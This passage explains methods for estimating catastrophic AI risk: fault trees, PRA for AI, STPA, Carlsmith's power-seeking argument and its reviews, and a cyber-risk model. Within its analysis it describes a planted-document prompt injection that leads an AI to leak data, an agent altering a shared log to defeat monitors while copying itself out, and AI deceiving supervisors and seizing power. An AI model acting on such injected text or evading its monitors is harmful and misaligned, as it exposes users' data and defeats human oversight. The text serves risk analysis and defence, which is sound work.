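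Barrett and Baum deliberately left two gates concerning the safety of the AI's goals undecided and labelled them "AND/OR?". One joins four kinds of measure that developers could build into a seed AI before takeoff: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction during takeoff, and anything else. If any one kind is enough to make the AI safe, safety fails only when all four fail, so the gate is an AND gate. It is an OR gate if the AI needs all four, because a single failure is then enough. If each kind has an independent 50% chance of failing, the probability that safety fails is 6% with an AND gate and 94% with an OR gate. Better estimates of the four probabilities would not show which gate is right, because the doubt is about the structure of the calculation and not its inputs. Barrett and Baum suggest handling this model uncertainty by assigning a probability to each version of the gate.

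Influence diagrams add possible interventions to the analysis. An influence diagram is a Bayesian network (a graph of variables whose probabilities depend on one another) with decisions added. Arrows run from each event or decision to the events it influences. An arrow is weaker than a gate in a fault tree, because it means that one thing changes the probability of another without determining whether it happens. For example, a project might have a 40% chance of creating a superintelligence without any containment if nobody reviews its research, and a 10% chance if a review board does. Putting each figure into the fault tree in turn would show how much the board reduces the probability of a catastrophe.

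ASI-PATH includes five interventions: review boards, support for safety research, enhancement of human abilities, confinement of the AI, and other AIs that keep it in check. Barrett and Baum draw a separate arrow from an intervention to each event it might influence. They suggest review boards might work better on a large project to imitate parts of the brain than on an AI that emerges from existing networks. Enhanced humans might keep up with a slow takeoff but would have no time to intervene in a fast one.

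The 40% and 10% above are invented because ASI-PATH contains no probabilities and treats each event as either happening or not. Barrett and Baum explain that many of the values were highly uncertain and that estimating them rigorously would take much more research. Because of the stakes, they still wanted someone to make careful estimates. They also argued that established methods can be used for superintelligence despite its novelty, since the risk still consists of events and conditions involving people and the technologies they develop.

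An analysis without numbers can still guide research and monitoring, but people may also choose one to avoid an unwelcome estimate. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes an early calculation that gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success. The result discouraged the agency from quantifying risk again until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

### Finding pathways without a record of failures

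Barrett and Baum took the structure of ASI-PATH from published work on superintelligence, so it mostly contains dangers that earlier writers had already discussed. A reactor engineer can also go through a list of parts and look up how each has failed before. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, offer a substitute for that list. Their framework, "PRA for AI", adapts probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the engineering practice of breaking a rare failure into smaller events and combining their estimated probabilities. Assessors work through four categories of "aspects":

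- capabilities, such as planning;
- domain knowledge, such as biochemistry;
- affordances, meaning the inputs, settings and surroundings that let the system act, such as internet access;
- impact domains, where the harm is felt, such as people's health or public infrastructure.

Pathways start from the first three categories and end in the fourth. The framework divides each category into finer levels, down to individual hazards, and assessors add hazards specific to their system. They take one aspect at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible for that system with everything else unchanged, and ask what harm becomes possible. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis. Assessors can also examine combinations of aspects. For instance, good reasoning and detailed knowledge of cybersecurity might become far more dangerous once the system has privileged access to a network.

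At each stage, assessors have to consider harm from competence as well as from incompetence. Ordinary tests are better at finding mistakes than at finding cases where a system succeeds at something nobody wanted. Competence and incompetence can also occur together, as when a system plans well but doesn't understand the side effects of its plan.

Assessors then trace pathways in both directions. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system can add outside documents to the store of information it consults. Tracing forwards, assessors start with an attacker who plants a document containing hidden instructions. The system stores the document and later retrieves it while handling a routine query, then follows the instructions and sends private data to someone who should not have it. Tracing backwards, assessors start from the leak and look for other causes, which they could easily have missed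 by starting with the planted document. For example, the system might have misjudged who was allowed to see a file, with no attacker involved.

The framework also lists ways a harm can spread or grow between steps. For example, a biased diagnosis harms one patient, but if many hospitals adopt similar AI systems, the same group of people may get worse treatment at all of them.

Without failure records, assessors have little basis for choosing between a probability of 0.2% and one of 0.3%. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask them only for a likelihood band. The highest of the nine bands runs from odds of 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything less likely than 1 in a trillion. The seven bands in between span eleven factors of ten, so some must be wider than one. Assessors still need evidence to choose a band, and Wisakanto and colleagues make them write down their assumptions and reasons.

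The framework also has six severity bands, from marginal harm to global catastrophe, and a table that converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. The summary reports the highest level found for each group of aspects, so that averaging does not hide a single high-risk scenario. However, the number of scenarios does not affect the summary. Ten independent scenarios that each have a 1-in-1,000 chance give about a 1-in-100 chance that at least one occurs, but the highest level is the same as for one such scenario. Readers of the summary therefore also need the framework's separate count of scenarios in each pair of bands.

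Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. They acknowledge that the ready-made categories may keep assessors from thinking of unusual risks. Their method makes the search for pathways more systematic, but it cannot show that the search is complete.

### Harm without a failed part

Fault trees encourage analysts to look for failures. Suppose the chlorine sensor at the waterworks is so far down the pipe that it takes ten minutes to register a dose. The agent sees a low reading and adds a permitted dose. The reading doesn't change, so the agent keeps adding permitted doses. By the time the sensor responds, the water is dangerous. The agent never ordered a dangerous dose and the limiter worked correctly, so neither minimal cut set covers this case.

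Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for such interactions. It treats harm as a result of inadequate control, whether or not any component has failed. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) sets out four stages. Analysts first name the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each process, including people, teams, programs and AI agents. Next, they ask how each control action could become unsafe, and finally work out scenarios that could lead to those unsafe actions.

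According to *From Silos to Systems* (2024), each controller has a way of making decisions and an internal picture of the process it controls. The agent's picture of the water is ten minutes old. A full description of an unsafe control action names the controller, the action, how it is unsafe, the circumstances and the hazard. Here, the agent adds a dose before earlier doses have reached the sensor, which can make the water dangerous. That description suggests making the agent wait until the sensor has registered the previous dose. Making the agent more accurate or the limiter more reliable would not have helped.

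An action can also be unsafe because it comes at the wrong time or lasts too long. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) suggests that these two types of unsafe action may be especially hard to deal with in AI because people and AI systems can work at such different speeds. For example, a supervisor's correct instruction to stop may arrive after the agent has finished.

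The same approach can cover how a developer manages its systems. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes a rule that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the actual capabilities and autonomy of the AI model in use. If the model exceeds them, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. A developer could break this rule by releasing a more capable model with safeguards designed for the previous one, even if neither the model nor the safeguards had a fault.

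STPA does not calculate how likely any of this is. An analyst who wants a probability can add the repeated small doses to the fault tree as another branch under an OR gate, so the two methods work well together. STPA is also limited to examining the controls that somebody has put on the map, and an AI system that deceives its supervisors may have ways of influencing them that no one has mapped.

### Failures that nobody can list in advance

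All these methods depend on someone thinking of the pathway. Jackson and colleagues object that traditional PRA assumes analysts can broadly identify the ways a system might fail. That assumption is much more reasonable for a reactor than for a general-purpose AI system, which people can use for almost anything and whose errors may look like correct answers.

Wisakanto and colleagues, who defend the use of PRA for AI, accept much of this objection and add to it. An engineer can estimate the reliability of a power grid from its generators, lines and breakers, but nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. New releases and further training also change how the system makes decisions. Unlike a mechanical part, an AI system may also find new ways to fail, for example by meeting its objective in a way the designers never anticipated. Blocking every route on the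 list could therefore lead it to one the list omits.

This last problem also arises outside AI. Barrett and Baum note that analysts have used fault trees for homeland security and nuclear war, where people also adapt to the defences they meet. But analysts know a good deal about what human opponents want and can do, and less about a future AI system, so there is more reason to doubt that a fault tree for AI is complete.

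Jackson and colleagues reply that building a risk model is useful even before anyone puts numbers in it, because it makes assumptions explicit, shows where evidence is missing and identifies the bottlenecks in a pathway. The point about missing evidence is convincing. Even with an incomplete tree, Barrett and Baum discovered that they didn't know which combinations of measures would make an AI's goals safe, and saw that this uncertainty was one of the most important in the analysis. Researchers can work on that question whatever else the tree omits.

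An incomplete tree can also show that a risk is too high. If its numbers are sound and it includes every safeguard, the missing pathways can only add to the total, so an unacceptable total is already a reason to act. A low total is much weaker evidence of safety, because the missing pathways could raise it.

Blocking a bottleneck protects against unlisted pathways only if the harm itself requires that bottleneck. In the first waterworks tree, preventing A appeared to reduce the risk to zero, but the repeated small doses bypass A. Every chlorine poisoning requires enough chlorine, so keeping only a small tank on site would limit them all, including those nobody has imagined. Analysts are more likely to find such bottlenecks by tracing backwards from the harm. For an engineered pandemic, one candidate is physically producing the pathogen, which somebody has to do however much AI helps them.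 For loss of control, an obvious candidate is the computers the AI system runs on, but only as long as people can still switch them off.

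## Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of conditions

If every gate in a fault tree is an AND gate, the chain rule gives the probability of the harm as a product of conditional probabilities. The best-known estimate of catastrophe from AI, in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), multiplies the conditional probabilities of six premises describing one route to catastrophe and arrives at about 5%. Critics have objected that chains like this can make almost anything look unlikely. The objection applies to some ways of choosing the numbers, but the multiplication itself is sound.

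### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked how likely it is that people will lose control of AI systems by 2070 and never regain it. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Power helps with almost any goal, so Carlsmith worried that a system with a flawed goal would seek it and resist anyone who tried to interfere.

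| Premise | Probability, given the premises above | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
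| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for premise 1 is Carlsmith's own forecast, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. He doubted premise 2 mainly because collections of specialised systems might handle most of the tasks that seem to need planning. He found premise 3 the hardest to judge. A system that would never seek power sounds very difficult to build, but a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it meets, and testing might expose many of the dangerous ones. For premise 4, he expected smaller accidents to come first and give people a chance to respond. The step from premise 4 to premise 5 is large, since the $1 trillion of damage in premise 4 is only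 about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

These probabilities are degrees of belief, and they rest mostly on argument. For *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), Hadshar interviewed six researchers who worked on this risk. Several said that the observed behaviour of AI systems was only a small part of why they were concerned. One guessed that conceptual arguments made up 60% of the case and examples 40%. Researchers have since had three more years to observe AI systems, so the balance may well have changed.

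Carlsmith asked readers to hold his numbers "very lightly". When he entered low and high estimates for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also doubted his estimates for more general reasons, because detailed visions of the future tend to be wrong in ways nobody discussing them considered, and because the people he talked to about AI were mostly friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

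He also tried a shorter version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which comes to 4.6%. This should be at least as high as the original 5.1%, because the shorter version drops the condition about incentives and anything that satisfies all six premises also satisfies the three. The gap is small next to a range of 1% to 40%, but it shows how hard it is to keep conditional probabilities consistent, even for someone trying to.

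In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without publishing new figures for the premises. Raising both of his 40% figures to 56% would be enough to produce the new total, but so would many other changes. Someone who disagrees with the total therefore can't tell which premise to dispute.

### Where the reviewers disagree

Open Philanthropy solicited reviews of the argument and published twelve. The reviewers included philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, among them Kokotajlo and Lifland, who later worked on *AI 2027*. Ten reviewers used Carlsmith's six premises, though David Wallace gave no probability for the last one. All figures below are percentages.

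| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
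| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

Thorstad put the overall risk at about 1 in 5 million. Nate Soares, who merged several of the premises, put it above 77%. Averaging such figures would hide most of the useful information in them, including how widely they differ.

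Most of the disagreement comes from a few of the premises. Thorstad doubted that the danger in premise 3 exists and that any loss of power would be permanent. If he had used Carlsmith's 40% for each of premises 3 and 5 and kept his other figures, his total would have been 0.7%, 32,000 times higher. Among the other nine, premises 1, 3 and 5 each account for roughly a quarter of the spread in the totals on a logarithmic scale, and premise 2 accounts for almost none.

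People can also reach similar totals from very different beliefs. Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner both arrived at totals near half a percent. Garfinkel thought developers might find it easy to select for systems that don't seek power, so his lowest figure was for premise 3. Aschenbrenner gave the same figures as Carlsmith for premises 2, 3 and 4. He expected the relevant systems to take longer to arrive, and he thought people could correct a failure fairly easily, with help from other AI systems. He also thought that AI systems that took over might have values only subtly different from ours.

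Wallace and the anonymous engineer both gave a total of 2%. Wallace doubted that anyone would build the systems by 2070, while the engineer was nearly sure that somebody would but expected early accidents to prompt effective corrections. If such systems became feasible next year, premise 1 would be certain, which would raise Wallace's total to 17% and the engineer's only to 2.5%. Only their probabilities for the separate premises show that the same news should affect their totals so differently.

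In 2023 a group of superforecasters estimated probabilities for the same premises. Their medians were higher than Carlsmith's for the first three (80%, 90% and 58%) and lower for the last three (25%, 5% and 40%). Premise 6 is the only one that no event could settle. Someone may agree that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity and still think that the systems would create a worthwhile future, or that they would have had a just claim to a share of power. Disagreement over that figure is mainly about ethics, and a good forecasting record doesn't help much with it.

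### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn that AI could wipe out humanity, believes that multiplying the probabilities of many stages usually gives a figure that is far too low. He calls this the multiple stage fallacy. His examples include the statistician Nate Silver's list of six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, and a blog post by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman's reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), quotes Yudkowsky's criticism at length. The criticism contains three separate claims.

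**People do not condition on the earlier stages.** Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had estimated Trump's chances in the later stages by picturing the candidate he knew in 2015, whom he expected to lose. But Trump could only reach those stages by winning the earlier ones, and a Trump who had won several primaries would be a stronger candidate than Silver had believed.

Multiplying the average probabilities of the steps can greatly understate the risk. Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps. There is a 50% chance that all six steps have a probability of 0.9 each, and a 50% chance that they all have a probability of 0.3 each. In either case, the steps are independent. The average probability of a step is 0.6, and 0.6⁶ is 4.7%. But the probability of all six steps happening is 0.9⁶, or 53.1%, in the first case and 0.3⁶, or 0.07%, in the second. The correct answer is the average of these two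 results, 26.6%.

The chain rule also gives 26.6%, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The first step has a probability of 60%. If it happens, the world is more likely to be a dangerous one, so the second step has a probability of 75%. The remaining four have probabilities of 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%. The mistake was to use 60% for every step, which ignored the evidence from earlier steps.

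In Carlsmith's argument, the hidden difference between worlds might be how competently people respond to danger. If AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage despite earlier accidents, the response so far has probably been poor and may well be poor again. Carlsmith considered this, writing that things would be "looking dire" by that point, but still gave premise 5 only 40%. Soares, who expects an incompetent response throughout, thought that anyone assuming the earlier premises were true should be much more pessimistic.

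Kaufman replied that his cryonics figures had always been conditional, as a footnote explained. For example, his probability that the company storing the bodies would go out of business assumed that society had not collapsed first. But he conceded that it is very hard to imagine several surprising events and then believe in them as fully as if they had happened. He thought this was a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

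**People avoid very high probabilities.** Someone unwilling to go above 80% on any step can give a six-step argument at most 26%, and a ten-step argument at most 11%. A sceptic can therefore lower the total by adding steps. Hadshar regrouped Carlsmith's argument into four claims, which she called preconditions, misalignment, power-seeking and existential consequences. The same person could give her version up to 41%, although it is the same argument.

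The number of steps should not change the final probability. If an analyst splits a premise with a probability of 40% into two, the new probabilities have to multiply to 40%, so they would be about 63% each if they are equal. People who answer the split questions separately may not check this. Kaufman admitted to a similar error in his first attempt. He had included so many categories for "other" problems that together they implied a 75% chance of cryonics failing for reasons he hadn't named.

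Using fewer steps also has a drawback, as Carlsmith pointed out. The answer to a single question such as "Will AI take over?" still depends on many conditions, which people may forget when they answer it directly. The best check is probably to estimate the risk both ways and investigate any difference. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, while their overall estimate was 1%. In both cases the product is lower than the direct estimate, as Yudkowsky would predict. The superforecasters' gap is weaker evidence, because the median answers to six questions can come from six different people and need not multiply to any one person's overall estimate.

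**People leave out alternative routes.** A chain gives the probability that every listed condition holds, but the harm might occur without some of them. Carlsmith accepted this and described his figure as a lower bound. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system lacking at least one of his three properties might seek power. He thought these cases would add a percentage point or two. He excluded catastrophes that do not involve AI systems seeking power, such as people using AI to seize power.

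Leaving out other routes matters more for some conclusions than for others. Kaufman thought the only plausible route to revival was scanning the brain and running a copy on a computer. He gave the main alternative, physically reviving the body, a probability below 0.1%. If he was right, leaving it out was harmless. For AI, Lifland gave 30% for Carlsmith's scenario and 35% to 40% for all existential catastrophes involving AI, so by his estimates the other routes added at least a sixth to the probability of Carlsmith's scenario alone.

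Yudkowsky describes habits that make the inputs too low, and none of the three claims is an objection to multiplication itself. The chain rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds whether or not anyone writes the steps down. Two examples cannot show whether these habits usually do more harm than the habits of people who guess the total directly. Kaufman pointed out that businesses routinely estimate how many website visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step. He said these estimates are far better than guesses at the overall rate. But businesses have data on every step and soon find out how many people bought something, while an analyst of AI catastrophe has no such data or feedback.

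### Safeguards that fail together

Shared causes matter even more when the conditions are failures of safeguards, because the probabilities are so small. Suppose a developer has three ways to catch an AI agent that tries to copy itself to an outside computer. A second AI model reviews what the agent does, a program looks for unusual activity, and an employee checks a daily report. Each safeguard fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 1 time in a million.

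But suppose all three rely on the same activity log, and the agent sometimes alters it. The altered log is what engineers call a common cause, a single factor that makes several safeguards fail together. If 5% of each safeguard's failures come from the altered log, all three fail together at least 5% × 1/100 of the time, or 1 in 2,000. The chance that they all fail separately adds less than 1 in a million. The overall risk is about 500 times higher than a calculation that assumes independence would give, even though 95% of each safeguard's failures are independent of the others.

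Conditional probabilities again show the error. The first safeguard fails 1% of the time. When it fails, the second also fails about 6% of the time. When both fail, the altered log is by far the most likely explanation, so the third and last safeguard also fails about 85% of the time, even though it looks strong when tested by itself.

The shared log changes which improvements are worth making. Adding a fourth safeguard that reads the same log would leave the risk at about 1 in 2,000, whereas assuming independence would give 1 in 100 million. Halving the chance that the agent alters the log would halve the risk. Replacing one of the three safeguards with one that doesn't use the log, such as a physical limit on outgoing data, would reduce the risk to about 1 in 170,000, assuming the new safeguard also fails 1 time in 100.

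The 5% is hard to measure. Ordinary tests of one safeguard can establish that it fails 1 time in 100, but the developer would need many thousands of tests of all three together to measure a joint failure rate of 1 in 2,000. A capable AI system could also be a common cause of failure itself. Unlike a flood, a system trying to escape might look for a weakness that all three safeguards share. Carlsmith made this contrast between AI and earlier technology, noting that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

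### When "or" misleads

Listing many alternative routes to a catastrophe can instead make the estimated probability too high. Suppose someone describes ten ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe and gives each a probability of 7%. If the ten are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or 52%. But perhaps every route requires an AI system with the goal of harming people, which has a probability of 10%, and each route then has a 70% chance of succeeding. Each route still has a probability of 7%, but the probability that at least one occurs can't be more than 10%.

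People's reluctance to give extreme probabilities can also make the total too high when many routes to disaster are combined. Many people would consider 1% a cautious estimate for a far-fetched route, when the right figure might be 1 in 100,000. If fifty such routes are independent and each is given 1%, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is 39%. Few writers do this calculation. More often they say that there are many routes to disaster and leave the reader with the impression that the total is high, which is harder to check.

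Soares and Lifland thought that Carlsmith had used the wrong list. Carlsmith listed what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, but Soares believed that disaster was the default and wanted a list of what must go right for people to survive. Rewording the premises cannot settle this by itself. When Carlsmith restated his six premises as ways in which things could turn out fine, they necessarily gave a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. The disagreement is about outcomes that neither list mentions. Carlsmith's calculation leaves them out of the risk, while one based on Soares's list would leave them out of the chance of survival.

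Humanity has so far survived nuclear weapons without a complete plan, though a list of strict requirements for survival would have made that look almost impossible. This favours listing the conditions for catastrophe instead. But many developers may build powerful AI, and if any one of them could cause a catastrophe, safety requires all of them to avoid it, which favours listing the conditions for survival. The choice depends on how easily one mistake could become irreversible, and an analyst should argue for an answer to that question before drawing up either list.

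When the steps are all needed for survival, failing to condition on earlier steps makes catastrophe look too likely rather than too unlikely. Suppose the six steps with probabilities of 0.9 or 0.3 are now problems that people have to solve to survive. Multiplying without conditioning gives a 4.7% chance of survival and a 95% chance of catastrophe. The correct figures are 26.6% and 73%.

In a recent dispute, some people who expect a catastrophe argued that many things will change at once when AI systems become too powerful to correct. Developers might foresee most of the changes, but they would have to handle all of them on the first attempt, which hardly ever happens with complicated technology. A critic replied that this is the multiple stage fallacy used to support pessimism. If 24 things have to go right and each has an independent 95% chance, the chance that all do is 29%. For an overall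 chance of 90%, each would need a 99.6% chance, a figure that most people would hesitate to give even if it were correct.

The critic compared the problem with AI systems that draw pictures. Such a system has to learn what hands and birds look like, which colours go together and much else. It learns all of these by one general method, so success with some makes success with others more likely. Multiplying the separate probabilities of learning each one could have led someone to conclude, wrongly, that the system would never work. If an AI system's good behaviour likewise has a single cause, that behaviour might survive 24 changes almost as easily as one.

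Others answered that the early picture generators were terrible and improved only because their developers could try again, since a badly drawn hand hurts nobody. This is a good reply to the analogy, but it doesn't justify the multiplication. How well earlier successes predict later ones depends on how the developers achieved them. If they prevented a series of minor problems before they occurred, there is some reason to expect them to prevent the next one, whereas fixing each problem after noticing it is a different skill, which is no use if the next problem is fatal.

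### Giving each premise a range

Carlsmith was unsure of his probabilities, so it seems natural to replace each with a range of possible values, though the consequences are easy to misread.

Suppose premise 3 is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, instead of 40%. The total becomes either 2.6% or 7.7%, and the average is still 5.1%. If premise 5 is uncertain in the same way and the two premises are independent, there are four equally likely totals: 1.3%, 3.9%, 3.9% and 11.6%. The average is still 5.1%, but the median falls to 3.9%. If the two premises are always high together or low together, the total is either 1.3% or 11.6%, and the average rises to 6.4%.

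The general rule for two uncertain quantities is:

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

E stands for the average, and cov(x, y) is the covariance, which is positive when x and y tend to be high together and zero when they are independent. Uncertainty that the premises share therefore raises the average total, while uncertainty about independent premises leaves it unchanged.

Researchers rebuilt Carlsmith's argument in Analytica, a program for working with uncertain quantities, so that users could enter their own figures and spread each one over a range. They based the spread on how much his reviewers had disagreed. As they widened the ranges around Carlsmith's figures, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%. The average fell only slightly, because a few very high estimates balanced the many low ones, so the lower median doesn't mean that being less certain makes the world safer. The average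 fell at all because the program kept the median of each premise fixed rather than its average. If the six premises are instead things that must go right, wider ranges make a catastrophe look more likely. The Analytica version also treats the premises as independent.

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay by a health economist who writes as Froolow, draws a much stronger conclusion from the same effect. Froolow surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises, except that they assumed somebody would invent artificial general intelligence and separated an AI that escapes control from one that people deliberately use to cause a disaster. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% risk from AI that escapes control. When asked for that figure directly, the respondents gave an average of 23.2%.

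Froolow then applied a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why we see no alien civilisations. A computer picked one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Slightly more than half the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean was 1.6%, which Froolow presented as the best estimate of the risk. The essay concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

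The method suits the question about aliens better than the question about AI. The essay borrows an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God tosses a coin and creates ten billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is five billion, but an empty sky would not be surprising, because its probability is one half. The average therefore does not help someone who wants to know how likely it is that we are alone. By contrast, when the risk of a catastrophe might be high or low, its overall probability is the average of the possible risks. In the example with two kinds of world, the risk is 53.1% or 0.07%, and a fair bet on the catastrophe would use 26.6%. Anyone who offered odds based on the geometric mean of the two risks, which is 2%, would expect to lose a lot of money.

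Froolow accepted that people could dispute whether 1.6% gives fair betting odds, and put the ordinary average at perhaps 15%. Most of the tenfold reduction in risk therefore came from reporting a different kind of average, not from the respondents' uncertainty.

The method also assumes that answers to different questions are independent. The computer might combine one person's answer about how hard it is to make AI safe with another person's answer about whether people could contain it. This removes any correlation between the answers, and Froolow warned that the method is "incredibly brittle" if such correlations exist.

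Multiplying each of the ten reviewers' own answers together (counting Wallace's missing figure as 100%) gives an average risk of 10.2%. Mixing the answers at random across reviewers gives an average of 5.6%. The average falls because reviewers who gave high figures for some conditions tended to give high figures for others. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave high figures for almost everything, while Garfinkel gave several low ones. The group is small and was not chosen to be representative, so the exact size of the effect means little, but the result is evidence against independence in the argument the survey was based on.

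However, mixing the answers does not change the geometric mean. In the example where premises 3 and 5 could each be 20% or 60%, the geometric mean is 3.9% whether the two are independent or always move together. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the geometric mean depends only on the average logarithm of each premise. A better treatment of correlation would therefore leave the 1.6% almost unchanged. This is a weakness of the geometric mean as a measure of risk, since premises that move together make catastrophe more likely.

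The geometric mean is also very sensitive to a single low answer. Without Thorstad, the geometric mean of the ten reviewers' answers would rise from 1.2% to 4.2%, while the ordinary average would rise only from 10.2% to 11.4%. The spread of opinion among survey respondents also differs from a spread of possible worlds. If half of the respondents think the risk is below 3%, there isn't necessarily a 50% chance that they are right.

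The essay's case for looking at the whole distribution is stronger when the aim is to decide what to research. In the example with two kinds of world, the average is 26.6%, but one good piece of evidence could move the estimate to 53% or to almost zero, so research that could tell the two apart would be very valuable. Froolow found that one of the most informative survey questions was whether an AI that had begun to do serious damage would go on to disempower humanity. The self-described experts gave this an average probability of 76%, compared with 57% for the whole group, and that difference explains more than half of the gap between the two groups' totals.

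## Quantitative models that link AI capabilities to damage

Carlsmith and his reviewers had to judge AI systems that did not yet exist. Analysts have more evidence on cyber crime, because attacks happen every day, some victims report their losses, and researchers can test how well AI models perform hacking tasks. Two groups have designed risk models, both Bayesian networks, that start from an AI system's capabilities. The model from the research organisation SaferAI gives its result as a sum of money, and the one from the University of California, Berkeley gives a level of risk.

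### A network with three variables

In a Bayesian network, as in an influence diagram, arrows run from each variable to the variables it influences. Each variable has a table of probabilities, with a row for every combination of values of the variables that directly influence it. The network below uses invented numbers to model one phishing email, a message that tries to trick an employee into giving away a password.

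```
An AI model wrote the email ───┐
                               ├──> An employee gives away a password
The email filter is outdated ──┘
```

No arrows lead to the first two variables, so each needs only one probability. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an AI model wrote the email and, independently, a 20% chance that the filter is outdated. The third variable needs four probabilities.

| AI wrote the email | Filter is outdated | Probability that an employee gives away a password |
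|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1% |
| No | Yes | 20% |
| Yes | No | 10% |
| Yes | Yes | 30% |

(An OR gate in a fault tree is a table of this kind, with the entries 0%, 100%, 100% and 100%.)

Multiplying each entry by the probability of its row gives 0.56%, 2.8%, 2.4% and 1.8%. These add up to 7.6%, the overall chance of losing a password. If the company learns that an AI model wrote the email, only the last two rows apply, and the chance rises to 14%.

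Analysts can also use the network to reason from an effect back to its causes. If an employee gives away a password, the probability that an AI model wrote the email rises from 30% to 56%, because the two rows with AI account for 4.2 of the 7.6 percentage points. The probability that the filter is outdated rises from 20% to 61%. If an engineer then finds that the filter is outdated, the probability that AI wrote the email falls to 39%, since the outdated filter already explains much of what happened.

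These updates are only as accurate as the figures in the table. If the true figure in the second row were 5% instead of 20%, the same investigation would have ended with a 72% probability that AI wrote the email.

### From a benchmark score to annual damage

In December 2025 Murray and colleagues set out SaferAI's method, which has six steps, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyber attack. The method calculates the damage to expect in a year:

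annual damage = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

For example, if 100 criminal groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, 5% of attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000, the expected damage is $50 million a year.

The analysts begin by sorting attacks by actor, target and method. As scenarios, they keep the combinations that are realistic, have been common and would probably become noticeably worse with AI. Choosing scenarios where AI will probably help is sensible for studying how it helps, but the results can't show how often AI helps attackers in general.

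Next, the analysts break each scenario into parameters. The probability of success is itself a product, with one term for each stage of the attack. The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 attacker tactics, such as initial access (getting into a network) and lateral movement (spreading within it). They include a tactic only if failing at it would stop the whole attack, so the stages combine like the inputs of an AND gate.

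The third step is to estimate the baseline, meaning the risk when AI gives attackers little or no help. The figures come from police, government agencies, security companies and news reports, and an expert checks each baseline. The evidence is patchy even for ordinary crime. Attackers rarely publicise their failures, many victims keep quiet to protect their reputations, and sources give widely different values for the same statistic.

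The fourth step is to pick indicators of what an AI system can do. Murray and colleagues examined two dozen cyber-security benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because the questions were multiple-choice or because an AI model marked the answers. They kept only Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities that companies had paid people to find.

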